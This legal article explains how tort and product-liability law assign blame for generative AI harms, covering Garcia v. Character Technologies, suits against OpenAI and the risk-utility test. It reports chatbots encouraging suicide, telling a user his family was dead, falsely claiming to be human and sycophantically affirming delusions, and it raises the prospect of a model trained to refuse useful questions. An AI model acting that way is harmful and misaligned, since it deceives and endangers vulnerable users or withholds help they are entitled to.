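# Who pays when generative AI causes harm: liability of model developers, deployers and users

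## Who makes, deploys and uses a generative model, and how the law assigns blame

The law of liability for generative AI determines who pays when a model that writes text or makes images contributes to a death, fraud, defamation or some other loss. Most of this law is tort law, which lets an injured person recover money from whoever wrongfully caused the injury. In the United States, tort law is mainly state law, and judges developed much of it case by case. In the European Union, a directive on defective products, which covers software, applies alongside national rules. Generative models are hard to fit into both systems because several parties, who often don't know one another, each help make what reaches the injured person.

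One early case involved a developer, a deployer and a user. EleutherAI, an open-source AI group, trained the language model GPT-J and released it for anyone to use. Chai Research, a Palo Alto company, fine-tuned GPT-J (trained it further for its own purpose) and used it to build a companion app, where people chat with invented characters such as a "possessive girlfriend". A Belgian man whom the press called Pierre, anxious about global warming and increasingly cut off from family and friends, talked for six weeks to a character named Eliza and then killed himself. *He Would Still Be Here* (Vice, 2023) reports that his widow supplied chat logs in which the bot professed love for him and told him that his wife and children were dead. By her account and the logs, it also encouraged him to end his life.

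One of Chai's co-founders told Vice that it would be wrong to blame EleutherAI's underlying model, since "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's own work. Chai had also launched without directing users who discussed suicide to a crisis service, as most social networks already did. In a press account preserved by the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, reporters discussed suicide with a Chai bot and were never referred to one. The company added a referral after the death, but when Vice tried the updated app, the bot still gave out dangerous information if a tester asked for it outright.

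EleutherAI is the developer, Chai the deployer and Pierre the user. The crisis notice is a safeguard, a term for any measure that makes harmful output less likely or reduces its effect.

### What each party controls, and what it can know

The developer picks the training data, decides which requests the model learns to refuse, and chooses how to release it. The deployer writes the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation) and sets the input and output filters. The deployer usually also checks users' ages and monitors live conversations for signs of trouble. The user writes the prompt and decides what to do with the answer.

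Knowledge is just as scattered. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe developers who know their model's limits and failure modes but not how anyone will use it. Deployers are often smaller and less technically able, yet they adapt the model to the setting where the harm occurs. Users understand their own purposes best and may have no idea of the weaknesses that people further up the chain have already found. Reed and colleagues add a fourth figure, the recipient, who feels the effect of the system without having had any part in producing it. (The EU's AI Act, confusingly, calls the developer a "provider" and gives the name "deployer" to the party that Reed and colleagues call the user.)

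Knowledge of a risk does not always pass down the supply chain, sometimes because a company withholds it for commercial reasons and sometimes because the company does not know it has created the risk. The hardest case is a risk that arises only when components are combined. For example, the Singapore firm FoloToy built Kumma, a talking teddy bear, on OpenAI's models. Fox Business reports in *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities* that some test conversations with the toy lasted up to an hour, and that safeguards can fail over conversations of that length. The weakness was in the model, but the toymaker put the model inside something a child might talk to all afternoon. Companies tend to see no further than the firms they contract with directly, a limit that *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calls the "accountability horizon", a term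 borrowed from Cobbe and colleagues.

How a developer releases a model affects how much control it keeps afterwards. EleutherAI published GPT-J, so it could not cut off Chai when Chai's app went wrong. OpenAI sells access through an API, which sends each request from the deployer's software to OpenAI's own servers, so it can cut a customer off. It did this to FoloToy in November 2025, after the consumer group PIRG found the firm's toy Kumma giving advice on how to find and light matches, as OPB reported in *Consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025). OpenAI said that its rules apply to every developer using its API, and that it monitors and enforces them. That control may be looser in practice than it sounds. FoloToy went on claiming to offer OpenAI's models after the ban, though OpenAI told PIRG that the firm's access was still revoked, according to Futurism's *Model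 Behavior*. PIRG also found at least five AI toys online that were advertised as using Google's Gemini, although Google forbids developers to put its AI into products intended for minors.

The chain can be shorter or longer than Chai's. OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT, so it deals with users directly. A school can also stand between the developer and the user, as in a suit that reached federal court in California in November 2026. A North Carolina couple allege that Google's Gemini, on a school-issued Chromebook, "coached" their 13-year-old daughter's suicide plot, as Law360 reported in *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*.

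### Four kinds of harm

Pierre's case involved injury to the user, which can also occur without a companion chatbot or mental distress. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in California state court, alleging that ChatGPT had drawn up a schedule for tapering off the medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

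A user may also hurt someone else. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) discusses suits over such harm, in which plaintiffs rely on familiar claims such as negligence, strict products liability and wrongful death. The victims in these suits never used the model or accepted any terms of service.

False statements and fake images harm a person's reputation, privacy or dignity without causing physical injury. In *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings*, a 2026 case in the federal court for the Southern District of New York, the plaintiff alleges that a chatbot turned photographs of her into sexually explicit images when users asked it to. She sued only the tool's creator, not the users who wrote the prompts, according to *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (National Law Review, 2026).

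The remaining kind of harm is financial loss, such as savings sent to a fraudster who used a model to write the messages, or money lost by acting on a wrong answer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, find that the use of AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery is well documented, but that systematic data on how common or severe these harms are remain limited. The kinds of harm can overlap, for example when a blackmailer uses a fake nude image.

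### Negligence

Most accident law is based on negligence, which is liability for failing to take reasonable care. A plaintiff must prove a duty, a breach of it, causation and damage. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) explains these elements for American law. To see how they apply, suppose that Pierre's widow had sued Chai in an American court.

Duty means that the defendant owed the injured person some level of care, as drivers do to pedestrians. A company that invites the public into intimate conversation with its software probably owes its users some care, though a court would have to decide how much. Breach means that the defendant failed to provide that care. Here she could point out that the software showed no crisis notice, although social networks already did. The damage is the death.

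To establish causation, the plaintiff must prove two things. First, she must show that Pierre would not have died but for the breach, which is hard to prove because he was already in despair. Second, she must show that the link was direct enough for the law to count it (proximate cause), which mostly depends on whether Chai could reasonably have anticipated such an outcome. Pierre's own decision to act complicates the question of proximate cause, as it does in every suicide case.

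Many negligence claims against AI companies will depend on whether the harm was foreseeable. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's argument that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable or transparent. That seems right for a freak output, but the argument is much weaker for a companion app. Chatbots have existed for about sixty years, as the Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026) points out, and Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the original ELIZA program in 1966, was already disturbed by how readily people opened up to it. Chai gave its default character the same name. EleutherAI has a stronger argument than Chai that it could not have foreseen the harm, because it released a general model with no particular product in view. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) says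 developers of such models will find many final uses "hard, if not impossible, to foresee".

### Strict liability and the three kinds of defect

Strict liability applies even when the defendant was not careless. The main form relevant here is product liability, under which a commercial seller of a defective product pays for the injury the defect causes, even if the seller "has exercised all possible care". The quoted words come from section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a 1965 summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers and judges. Most states have adopted section 402A, and CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of an open casebook, reprints it. One reason courts give for this rule is that a business can usually absorb or insure against the loss better than an injured customer can.

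Two conditions in section 402A matter for a supply chain. The seller must be in the business of selling such products, and the product must reach the user "without substantial change in the condition in which it is sold". Chai's fine-tuning of GPT-J looks very much like a substantial change. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) applies the same logic to safeguards, arguing that if a downstream company removes them from a model, part of the liability should shift from the developer to that company.

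However, a developer does not escape liability merely because another company's name is on the app. The law has long dealt with makers of component parts. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case over a chatbot and an underage user, a federal district court allowed product claims to proceed against Google as the alleged maker of a component, the underlying language model. Such suits were still at an early stage and had produced no findings on the merits by August 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026). The *Garcia* court treated the chatbot as a "product" only in part, and whether software is a product at all remains a threshold dispute.

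The American Law Institute's third *Restatement*, from 1998, recognises three kinds of product defect, which a case about a pickup truck helps illustrate. In 1999 Tiburicio Ledesma's new Ford lurched, hit two parked cars and came to rest with its rear axle detached. He blamed a faulty bolt assembly, and a jury awarded him $215,380. The Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial in 2007 because the jury instructions had left out an essential element of a *manufacturing defect*, which is that the product must depart from the maker's own specifications. A single bolt that didn't meet Ford's specifications would qualify. If the specifications themselves had called for a bolt too weak for the load, every truck would have had the same flaw, and the claim would be for a *design defect*. Under the 1998 text, the plaintiff would then have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced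 a foreseeable risk. If the truck had been safe only when owners retightened the bolts every few thousand miles, and Ford had not told them, the claim would be for a *warning defect*, meaning inadequate instructions or warnings.

Copies of a model are identical, so a claim that a chatbot lacked a safeguard is nearly always a design defect claim. A claim that the company failed to disclose known risks to teenagers is a failure-to-warn claim. Manufacturing defect claims fit poorly, although a plaintiff might argue that a model departs from its intended design when it gives an answer the company trained it to refuse. St. Clair alleges design, warning and manufacturing defects.

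### Which losses product liability reaches

Product liability covers harm to people and property. The 1998 *Restatement* includes economic loss only if it results from an injury to the plaintiff, from certain injuries to someone else (as in a family's claim after a death), or from damage to the plaintiff's property other than the defective product itself. It therefore covers wages lost because of an injury but excludes purely financial loss.

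The Tennessee Supreme Court explained the reasoning in *Lincoln General Insurance Company v. Detroit Diesel Corporation* (2009). A bus caught fire on the motorway, allegedly because of a defective engine, but nobody was hurt and no other property burned. The insurer paid out $405,250 and tried to recover it in tort, but the court refused. It reasoned that a buyer can bargain over the risk that a product fails, or insure against it, whereas a bodily injury may be a catastrophe for which nobody has prepared. The court also noted the concern that tort claims for purely economic loss could expose a manufacturer to unlimited damages. Most states take the same approach, though the court counted at least three that do not. Courts are also wary of purely financial claims in ordinary negligence cases.

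The first two kinds of generative harm, bodily injury to the user or to a third party, fall within product liability if the software counts as a product. The fraud victim's financial loss normally does not, and neither does damage to reputation, for which the usual claim is defamation, a separate tort. This helps explain why St. Clair also pleads intentional infliction of emotional distress and violation of statutory privacy rights alongside her defect claims.

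### Why a long chain blunts both purposes of liability

Tort law exists mainly to compensate people who are wrongfully injured and to deter such injuries. In exceptional cases, it can also punish.

To be compensated, a victim needs a defendant they can find, prove a case against and collect from, and in a long chain these may be three different parties. St. Clair's anonymous prompters may be the most blameworthy and the hardest to find. Chai was easy to find but had only a handful of employees, which may limit what a victim could collect. Plaintiffs therefore have a strong reason to sue the largest company involved, and that company has a strong reason to blame parties further down the chain. Jurors may accept that argument. In experiments reported in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), mock jurors shifted fault from the AI system to its user. Under rules that make each wrongdoer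 pay only its own share, the victim loses the user's share if the user has no money.

Liability deters harm only if it falls on someone who could have prevented it. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, point out that whoever bears a loss invests in avoiding it, and that contracts between deployer and provider divide the loss between those two without protecting the person harmed. Reed and colleagues, writing about regulation rather than tort, conclude that placing every obligation on one party makes it answer for things it neither knows about nor controls. Microsoft, which sells AI models through its cloud, funded their project, and the conclusion suits a large supplier, but the difficulty is real. If only the developer pays, a toymaker has less reason to test its AI bear before selling it, while a developer that never pays can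 keep giving out access without asking who wants it or why.

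## Whether a generative model counts as a product

Product liability applies only to products, and companies that train or run chatbots usually argue that they do not sell one. A plaintiff who loses this point cannot use strict liability and usually has to prove negligence instead.

### Tangible things, ideas and services

Section 19 of the 1998 *Restatement* defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other items, such as land and electricity, qualify when their distribution and use are sufficiently similar to those of tangible personal property. Services do not qualify, even when a business sells them. A language model is a large file of numbers, so it probably has to qualify by analogy, like electricity. Legislators can settle the question by defining the term. The European Union has listed software as a product, and the AI LEAD Act,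 a bill in the US Senate, would do the same for AI systems.

Courts have long refused to treat ideas and information as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people sued the American publisher of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* after relying on the book to choose wild mushrooms to eat. Both had become critically ill and needed liver transplants. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, ruled against them. It held that product liability law covered the book as a physical object but not the ideas and expression in it. The court feared that strict liability for mistaken ideas would deter people from sharing ideas.

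In *Winter*, the Ninth Circuit distinguished the encyclopedia from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products. It explained that charts are highly technical tools, closer to a compass than to a book about how to use one, and added that software might also qualify as a product if it fails to yield the result for which it was designed. People use chatbots in both ways. Someone who asks ChatGPT which mushrooms are edible is using it like the encyclopedia, while someone who has it calculate a drug dose is using it more like a chart.

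Software companies also argue that they supply a service. Courts have typically seen software that way, and *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* considers it unclear whether they will extend strict liability to language models. The argument is strongest for a chatbot that runs on the company's own servers, because the user never receives a copy and the company can change the model at any time. The notes to section 19, however, suggest borrowing a distinction from sales law, which treats mass-marketed software as goods and custom-written software as a service. ChatGPT is hard to classify under that test because millions of people use the same model but each gets answers written for them.

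### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The leading ruling on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, which the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida issued on 21 May 2025. Judge Anne Conway was deciding a motion to dismiss, so she had to take the facts in the complaint as true and ask only whether they supported a plausible claim.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google after her son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself. According to her complaint, the founders were Google engineers who had worked on LaMDA, a chatbot model that Google refused to release, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left and started Character Technologies, which both develops its model and deploys it in Character A.I., an app where people talk to invented characters. The app was rated for ages twelve and up until August 2024. Setzer started using it in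 April 2023, when he was 14, and talked mainly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. Some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. He withdrew from his family, and in February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and told the Daenerys character that he could come home to her right then. The bot urged him to, and he killed himself moments later.

Florida has adopted section 402A, which does not define "product", so Judge Conway looked at other courts' decisions. Courts had generally refused to apply product law to words and ideas, for example when a mother blamed a video game for inspiring the stabbing of her son. They disagreed about online platforms. In 2023 a California state court found Facebook closer to a service, without considering whether its recommendation algorithm might be a product. A federal court in California, handling the combined suits over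 social media addiction, allowed product claims over particular functions of the platforms. Judge Conway also relied on a Florida trial court's ruling that the Lyft app was a product because the plaintiff, whom a Lyft driver had hit, objected to the app distracting drivers rather than to any idea it conveyed.

She then sorted Garcia's allegations in the same way. Some concerned content, such as the sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide. Others concerned design: the app did not confirm users' ages, had no reporting mechanism, gave its characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent content. She wrote that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

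The order relies heavily on that step, which is its weakest. An age check would have kept Sewell from having any conversation on the app, harmless or harmful. If that is enough to make a harmful conversation a design problem, nearly any complaint about content can become a complaint about a missing feature.

Lawyers disagree about what the court decided. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) write that it agreed with Garcia that the app was a product. According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, by lawyers at Arnold & Porter, the claims went ahead while the question "remained open". The order supports the first reading. In it, Judge Conway concludes that the app "is a product for the purposes of Plaintiff's product liability claims", but only where a claim rests on a defect in the app itself and not on the ideas it conveys. A few pages earlier she expressly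 left a question about free speech open, but she did not do so here. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* correctly describes the app as a product so long as the defect lies in its design.

A court can let a claim proceed without deciding whether an app is a product. In a tentative ruling on Uber's app, reproduced in Rulings.law's *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (2023), a California judge accepted as true the plaintiffs' allegation that the app was a product and left the proof for later. Judge Conway went further, but on facts that nobody had yet proved, and other courts do not have to follow a district judge's ruling.

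Her order also matters for companies further up the supply chain. She reasoned that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and had provided the chips and cloud service it needed to run. Those allegations were enough to keep Google in the case as the maker of a component part. The order does not address a developer such as EleutherAI, which published a finished model and had no further part in what Chai built.

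### The free-speech defence

Character Technologies' main defence was that the First Amendment protects its chatbot's output as speech, which users have a right to receive. Judge Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, much as a beer seller had once been allowed to challenge a law that discriminated against its young male customers. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The company had compared its characters to characters in video games and people on social media, where courts have protected speech, but had not explained why words that a language model strings together express anything. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves its moderation to a language model.

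Mealey's *Judge* (2025), a legal news report, stated that the chatbot's outputs "are not protected speech", which overstates the order, since the judge only declined to decide whether they were. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a page by a free-speech group, calls the analysis "cursory", and the criticism has some force. The judge accepted that the case concerned the rights of listeners, and a reader may have an interest in receiving a text whoever or whatever wrote it. It is therefore not obvious why protection should depend on whether a human chose the words.

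In July 2025 the court in *Garcia* refused to certify its order for an immediate appeal, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The case later settled before the court reached the merits, so no appeals court will review the order. Goldman had suggested in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope, but the settlement leaves that prediction untested in *Garcia*.

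### Does the split between design and content work?

The missing age check is easy to treat as a product defect, because the company could add one without changing any of the characters' replies, and the complaint would be the same whatever the characters talked about.

A bot's claim to be human is harder to classify as design or content. Garcia alleged that many characters, when asked, insisted that they were real people. These claims consist entirely of words, which suggests content. But they came from many characters and were about the product itself, and the company could probably have reduced them with an instruction in the system prompt, which suggests design. The court had already treated some words as design, since the mannerisms in the complaint included filler such as "Uhm" as well as an animation that imitated typing. Garcia could also avoid the question, because the court let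 her sue over the same behaviour under Florida's law against deceptive trade practices, which does not require a product.

If a chatbot tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is edible, that advice seems to be content rather than a product, and the claim is the same as in *Winter*. The plaintiff's lawyer will say that the defect was in the training, which should have made the model more careful about mushrooms. It is hard to see why that argument should fail if the argument about "Uhm" succeeds.

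With a printed book, the split between words and object matches a division of labour, because an author chooses the words and a printer makes the object. A language model has no such division. Training sets the model's weights, which, together with the system prompt and the conversation so far, determine how likely each next word is. The same process produces a friendly tone, a declaration of love and a mistake about a mushroom. The social media cases avoided this difficulty because other users had written the posts and the company had built the feed, so Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) is too quick to treat *Garcia* as applying the reasoning of those cases to a chatbot.

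Plaintiffs can argue that every sentence a model writes results from design, in which case product law would cover a mushroom guide written by a model but not the same guide written by a person. Companies can argue that training a model to say some things and avoid others is an editorial choice, which would turn most of the design into expression. In May 2026, in a father's suit over his son's suicide, Google argued that the "dynamic outputs" of chatbots are not suitable targets for product liability (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (National Law Review, 2026) also raises the practical problem that nobody may be able to trace a particular output to specific programming.

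A narrower version of the split might hold up. A court could ask whether the plaintiff objects to a particular message or to a tendency that the company could have measured and changed, rather than whether the harm came through words. A developer can run thousands of test conversations and count how often the model encourages suicide when a user mentions it. That rate is a property of every copy of the model, as a design defect must be, whereas a single bad sentence is weak evidence of the rate. Judges would still have to decide which answers are harmful, which is much easier for encouragement of suicide than for disputed medical advice.

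*Winter*'s concern that strict liability would frighten authors applies less directly to a model, because no author chose the words. *Winter*'s concern for readers still applies, because a company facing strict liability for every wrong answer might train its model to refuse to answer useful questions.

### The cases against OpenAI

The largest group of cases that could test these arguments is in San Francisco. On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI from four California counties, in the San Francisco County Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Coordination puts suits with shared questions before one judge, but each suit keeps its own facts. The suits include *Raine v. OpenAI*, brought by the parents of a teenager over safeguards that ChatGPT allegedly lacked, and one by First County Bank for the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose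 son killed her and then himself. Some of the other plaintiffs are suing over their own psychological harm.

The lawyers who asked for coordination had also brought *Garcia*, and their petition closely fits its holding. They blame ChatGPT's persistent memory, human-like mannerisms, tendency to prolong conversations, constant availability and "heightened sycophancy", meaning that it mirrors and affirms whatever the user feels. Memory and availability are plainly features of the software. Sycophancy tests the split between software features and content, because it exists only in what the model writes but appears across many conversations.

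OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and First County Bank opposed it. The order stayed the cases until a coordination judge was assigned and barred further challenges to the complaints in the meantime. It did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law, one of the groups behind the petition, announced three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old Lebanese boy, Mathias Habib. On 1 December KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

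The Adams killing has also reached federal court. Emily Lyons, representing the estate of Adams's son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions, including that his mother was spying on him. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause the case because of the state suit over the same events. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned that whether the model encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is a different question from whether it did so in a way that caused Soelberg's suicide. He did not rule on the merits or decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

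In October 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT "can't be considered a product, much less a defective one", in the words of Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. It also argued that a chatbot is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime. The widow of one victim, who says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, has told the court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Her claim will be harder to fit within *Garcia* than Garcia's own was. If the harm came from accurate facts that the gunman asked for, she will have to identify a defect in ChatGPT separate from the information it gave him.

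## The risk-utility test and the reasonable alternative design

A plaintiff who persuades a court that something is a product must still prove that it is defective. Comparing a unit with the maker's specifications can reveal a manufacturing defect but not a design defect, so courts need another standard for designs. American states disagree about which one to use. Courts developed the competing standards in cases about machinery, cars and asbestos, but Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *USA Trends and Developments*, expect courts to judge a software feature much as they would a guardrail.

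### Section 2(b)

Under section 2(b) of the 1998 *Restatement*, a design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" could have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks, and omitting it made the product "not reasonably safe". Justice Pariente (2015) reprints the section in *Aubin v. Union Carbide Corporation*, a Florida Supreme Court opinion. Courts decide whether a design is defective by weighing its risks against its benefits, hence the name "risk-utility test".

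A 1970 accident shows what the parties argue about. Ray Barker was standing in for the regular operator of a high-lift loader, a machine similar to a very large forklift, on a sloping building site in Santa Cruz, California. As he raised a load of lumber towards the second storey, his co-workers thought the loader was tipping and shouted at him to jump. He jumped, and a falling piece of lumber hit him. Tobriner (1978), in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co*, lists the alternatives that Barker's side proposed. Outriggers (arms that extend sideways to steady a machine) would probably have stopped the loader from tipping. A roll bar and seat belt would have let him stay in the cab. His side also proposed an automatic lock on the lever that keeps the load level, and a "park" position on the transmission.

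To decide whether such an alternative is reasonable, courts may consider how likely and serious the foreseeable harm was, what warnings came with the product, and what consumers expected of it, including expectations the maker's marketing created. California's list in *Barker* adds the mechanical feasibility of the safer design, its cost, and any drawbacks for the product or its users. Neither list gives any factor a fixed weight.

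### The Hand formula and its marginal form

The arithmetic behind the test comes from a negligence case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke away from a Manhattan pier and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller punctured the barge's hull. The barge sank with its cargo. The man in charge of it had gone ashore 21 hours earlier. If he had been aboard, he would have found the leak, and pumps on two nearby tugs could have kept the barge afloat. The federal appeals court in New York had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless.

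Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, reduced the question to three variables. P is the probability that the barge will break away, L is the size of the resulting loss, and B is the burden of taking adequate precautions. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

The probability of harm (P) was high because tugs were constantly moving barges about in a crowded wartime harbour. The burden of keeping a bargee aboard (B) included more than his wages, since he had to go ashore sometimes and the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". But he had no excuse for being away during working hours, so the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

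A design case compares two versions of a product, so only the difference between them counts. Write P₀ and L₀ for the probability and size of the loss with the existing design, and P₁ and L₁ for the same quantities with the alternative. If B is the extra cost of the alternative, the existing design is defective when

B < P₀L₀ − P₁L₁

The maker should have adopted the safer design if it cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. Economists call this a marginal comparison.

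Some invented figures show how the test works. Suppose that outriggers add $1,500 to the price of a loader and cut the chance of a tipping accident over the machine's life from 1 in 200 to 1 in 1,000. If an accident causes $600,000 of harm on average, the expected harm falls from $3,000 to $600. The outriggers prevent $2,400 of expected harm for $1,500, so a loader without them is defective. Now suppose that a slope sensor, costing another $1,000, would halve the remaining risk. It would prevent only $300 of expected harm, so a loader with outriggers and no sensor passes the test, even though it will occasionally injure someone. Real juries don't get figures like these. They hear experts disagree about every term in the formula, and then have to put a dollar value on an injury.

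The marginal form also limits what a plaintiff can attack. Twerski and Henderson (2009), in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs*, contrast it with an aggregate comparison, in which a jury would weigh all the harm done by a category of product against all its benefits. A jury could then condemn every high-lift loader, including the safest. Twerski and Henderson, the main drafters of the 1998 *Restatement*, write that American courts have never imposed this kind of liability.

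A plaintiff does not need to show an alternative design if the product's design is "manifestly unreasonable", meaning so dangerous and of so little use that no rational person who knew the facts would choose it. Breach of a safety statute or regulation can also remove this requirement, as can a malfunction that defeats the product's purpose.

### What the plaintiff must prove about the alternative

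According to FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions*, a plaintiff suing under section 2(b) may not simply criticise the design. The plaintiff must propose an alternative that was feasible when the maker sold the product, could have prevented or reduced the plaintiff's injury, and would not bring dangers as great as those it removes. A case over a 1984 car crash in California shows how a maker can contest all of these requirements.

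A Datsun skidded into Terri Soule's Chevrolet Camaro and tore loose the bracket that held the left front wheel. The wheel collapsed backwards into the underside of the floor, which crumpled, and both her ankles broke. In *Soule v. General Motors Corp*, her experts pointed to the Ford Mustang of similar years, whose frame would have limited how far the wheel could travel (Baxter, 1994). This was strong evidence that a safer design was feasible, because Ford was already selling one.

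General Motors replied that the Mustang's arrangement did not suit the Camaro and was not distinctly safer in all the collisions a car might suffer. It pointed out that a later Ford had adopted the Camaro's design. Its experts also said that no alternative would have helped, because the collision was too violent for any feasible weld to hold and Soule, who was apparently not wearing a seat belt, had broken her ankles against the floor before it crumpled. The jury awarded her $1.65 million without specifying the defect. The California Supreme Court held that the trial judge should have told jurors to reject the claim if a proper design would have left her with the same injuries. It upheld the award because the omission had made no difference.

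The dangers of an alternative design were also an issue in Barker's case, where the loader's maker argued that a seat belt would have made the machine more dangerous by slowing the operator's escape. In an earlier case about an exploding fuel tank, the California courts had recognised that moving a tank might prevent one kind of accident but cause more harm in more common ones. In the formula, such side effects raise P₁L₁, so the alternative prevents less harm than it first appears to, or none.

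### What an ordinary consumer expects

The older standard, the consumer-expectations test, grew out of section 402A of the 1965 *Restatement*. Under this test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it as intended or in another foreseeable way. The test greatly helps plaintiffs because they may not need an engineer to testify. In one California case, a bus turned sharply and threw a passenger from a seat that had no grab bar within reach. Her testimony and some photographs were enough to take the claim to a jury, because jurors know what it is like to ride a bus.

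In *Soule*, the California Supreme Court held that the trial judge should not have offered jurors the consumer-expectations test, because they do not know how a car's frame should behave when another car hits it at an angle. This limit can defeat a claim. In 2018 Mallory Harcourt left her key fob in a Tesla Model X that she had bought four days earlier. Her two-year-old son climbed in, put the car in gear and drove it into her, fracturing her leg and pelvis. The car had no start button, and she had not known about its optional PIN code. At trial she relied only on consumer expectations and gave up any claim based on risks and benefits.

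In *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), the California Court of Appeal affirmed a trial judge's decision to end the case without sending it to the jury, even though the judge had remarked that the plaintiff "may be right" that the car was defective. The appeal judges reasoned that nearly every accident surprises its victim, so if surprise were enough, every product would be defective. They doubted that consumers share any minimum expectation about how a car should guard against a toddler who finds the key inside.

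The consumer expectations test can also work against plaintiffs when a danger is obvious, so California refuses to make it the only test. Its Supreme Court had already allowed a claim over a power mower with an unguarded hole that anyone could see. Tobacco companies have asked courts to apply the consumer expectations test, since smokers can hardly say they expected cigarettes to be safe.

Twerski and Henderson object that jurors applying the consumer-expectations test draw on their own lives instead of the evidence, so a verdict may amount to the "jury's whim". They add that a maker could lose even if no design change would have been worth its cost. Pariente answers that manufacturers shape consumers' expectations through advertising that persuades people to buy. That is a good reason to hold a company to its own assurances about safety, but the argument is much weaker when, as with the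 Camaro's bracket, nobody has told consumers anything.

### California's burden of proof

The jury at Barker's trial found for the loader's maker by ten votes to two. In 1978 the California Supreme Court reversed the judgment because the trial judge had told jurors to ask whether the machine was "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use". The court replaced that instruction with two tests, and a plaintiff can win on either. The first is based on consumer expectations. The second weighs the design's risks against its benefits and shifts the burden of proof to the maker. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

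The court put the burden of proof on the manufacturer because manufacturers know far more than injured customers about the technical feasibility and cost of other designs. The manufacturer must persuade the jury, not just produce some evidence. This burden decides close cases. If jurors cannot tell whether outriggers were worth having, Barker loses under section 2(b) but wins in California. He also need not propose an alternative design there, though leaving the jury to imagine one would be risky.

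### Florida's position after Aubin

William Aubin supervised construction work in Florida from 1972 to 1974 and breathed dust from wall and ceiling materials that contained Union Carbide's asbestos. In 2008 doctors found that he had mesothelioma, an incurable cancer. At trial he proposed no safer design, and his lawyer told the judge that the law did not require one. The jury put his damages at $14,191,000 and Union Carbide's share of the fault at 46.25 per cent. After adjusting for that share and for settlements with others, the court entered judgment for $6,624,150.

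A Florida appeals court then applied the 1998 *Restatement* and overturned the award because it found no evidence that Union Carbide's processing had made the asbestos more likely to cause mesothelioma than raw asbestos. In 2015 the Florida Supreme Court rejected that approach, kept the consumer-expectations test and reinstated the judgment. The outcome on Aubin's evidence therefore depended on which definition of a defect the court applied.

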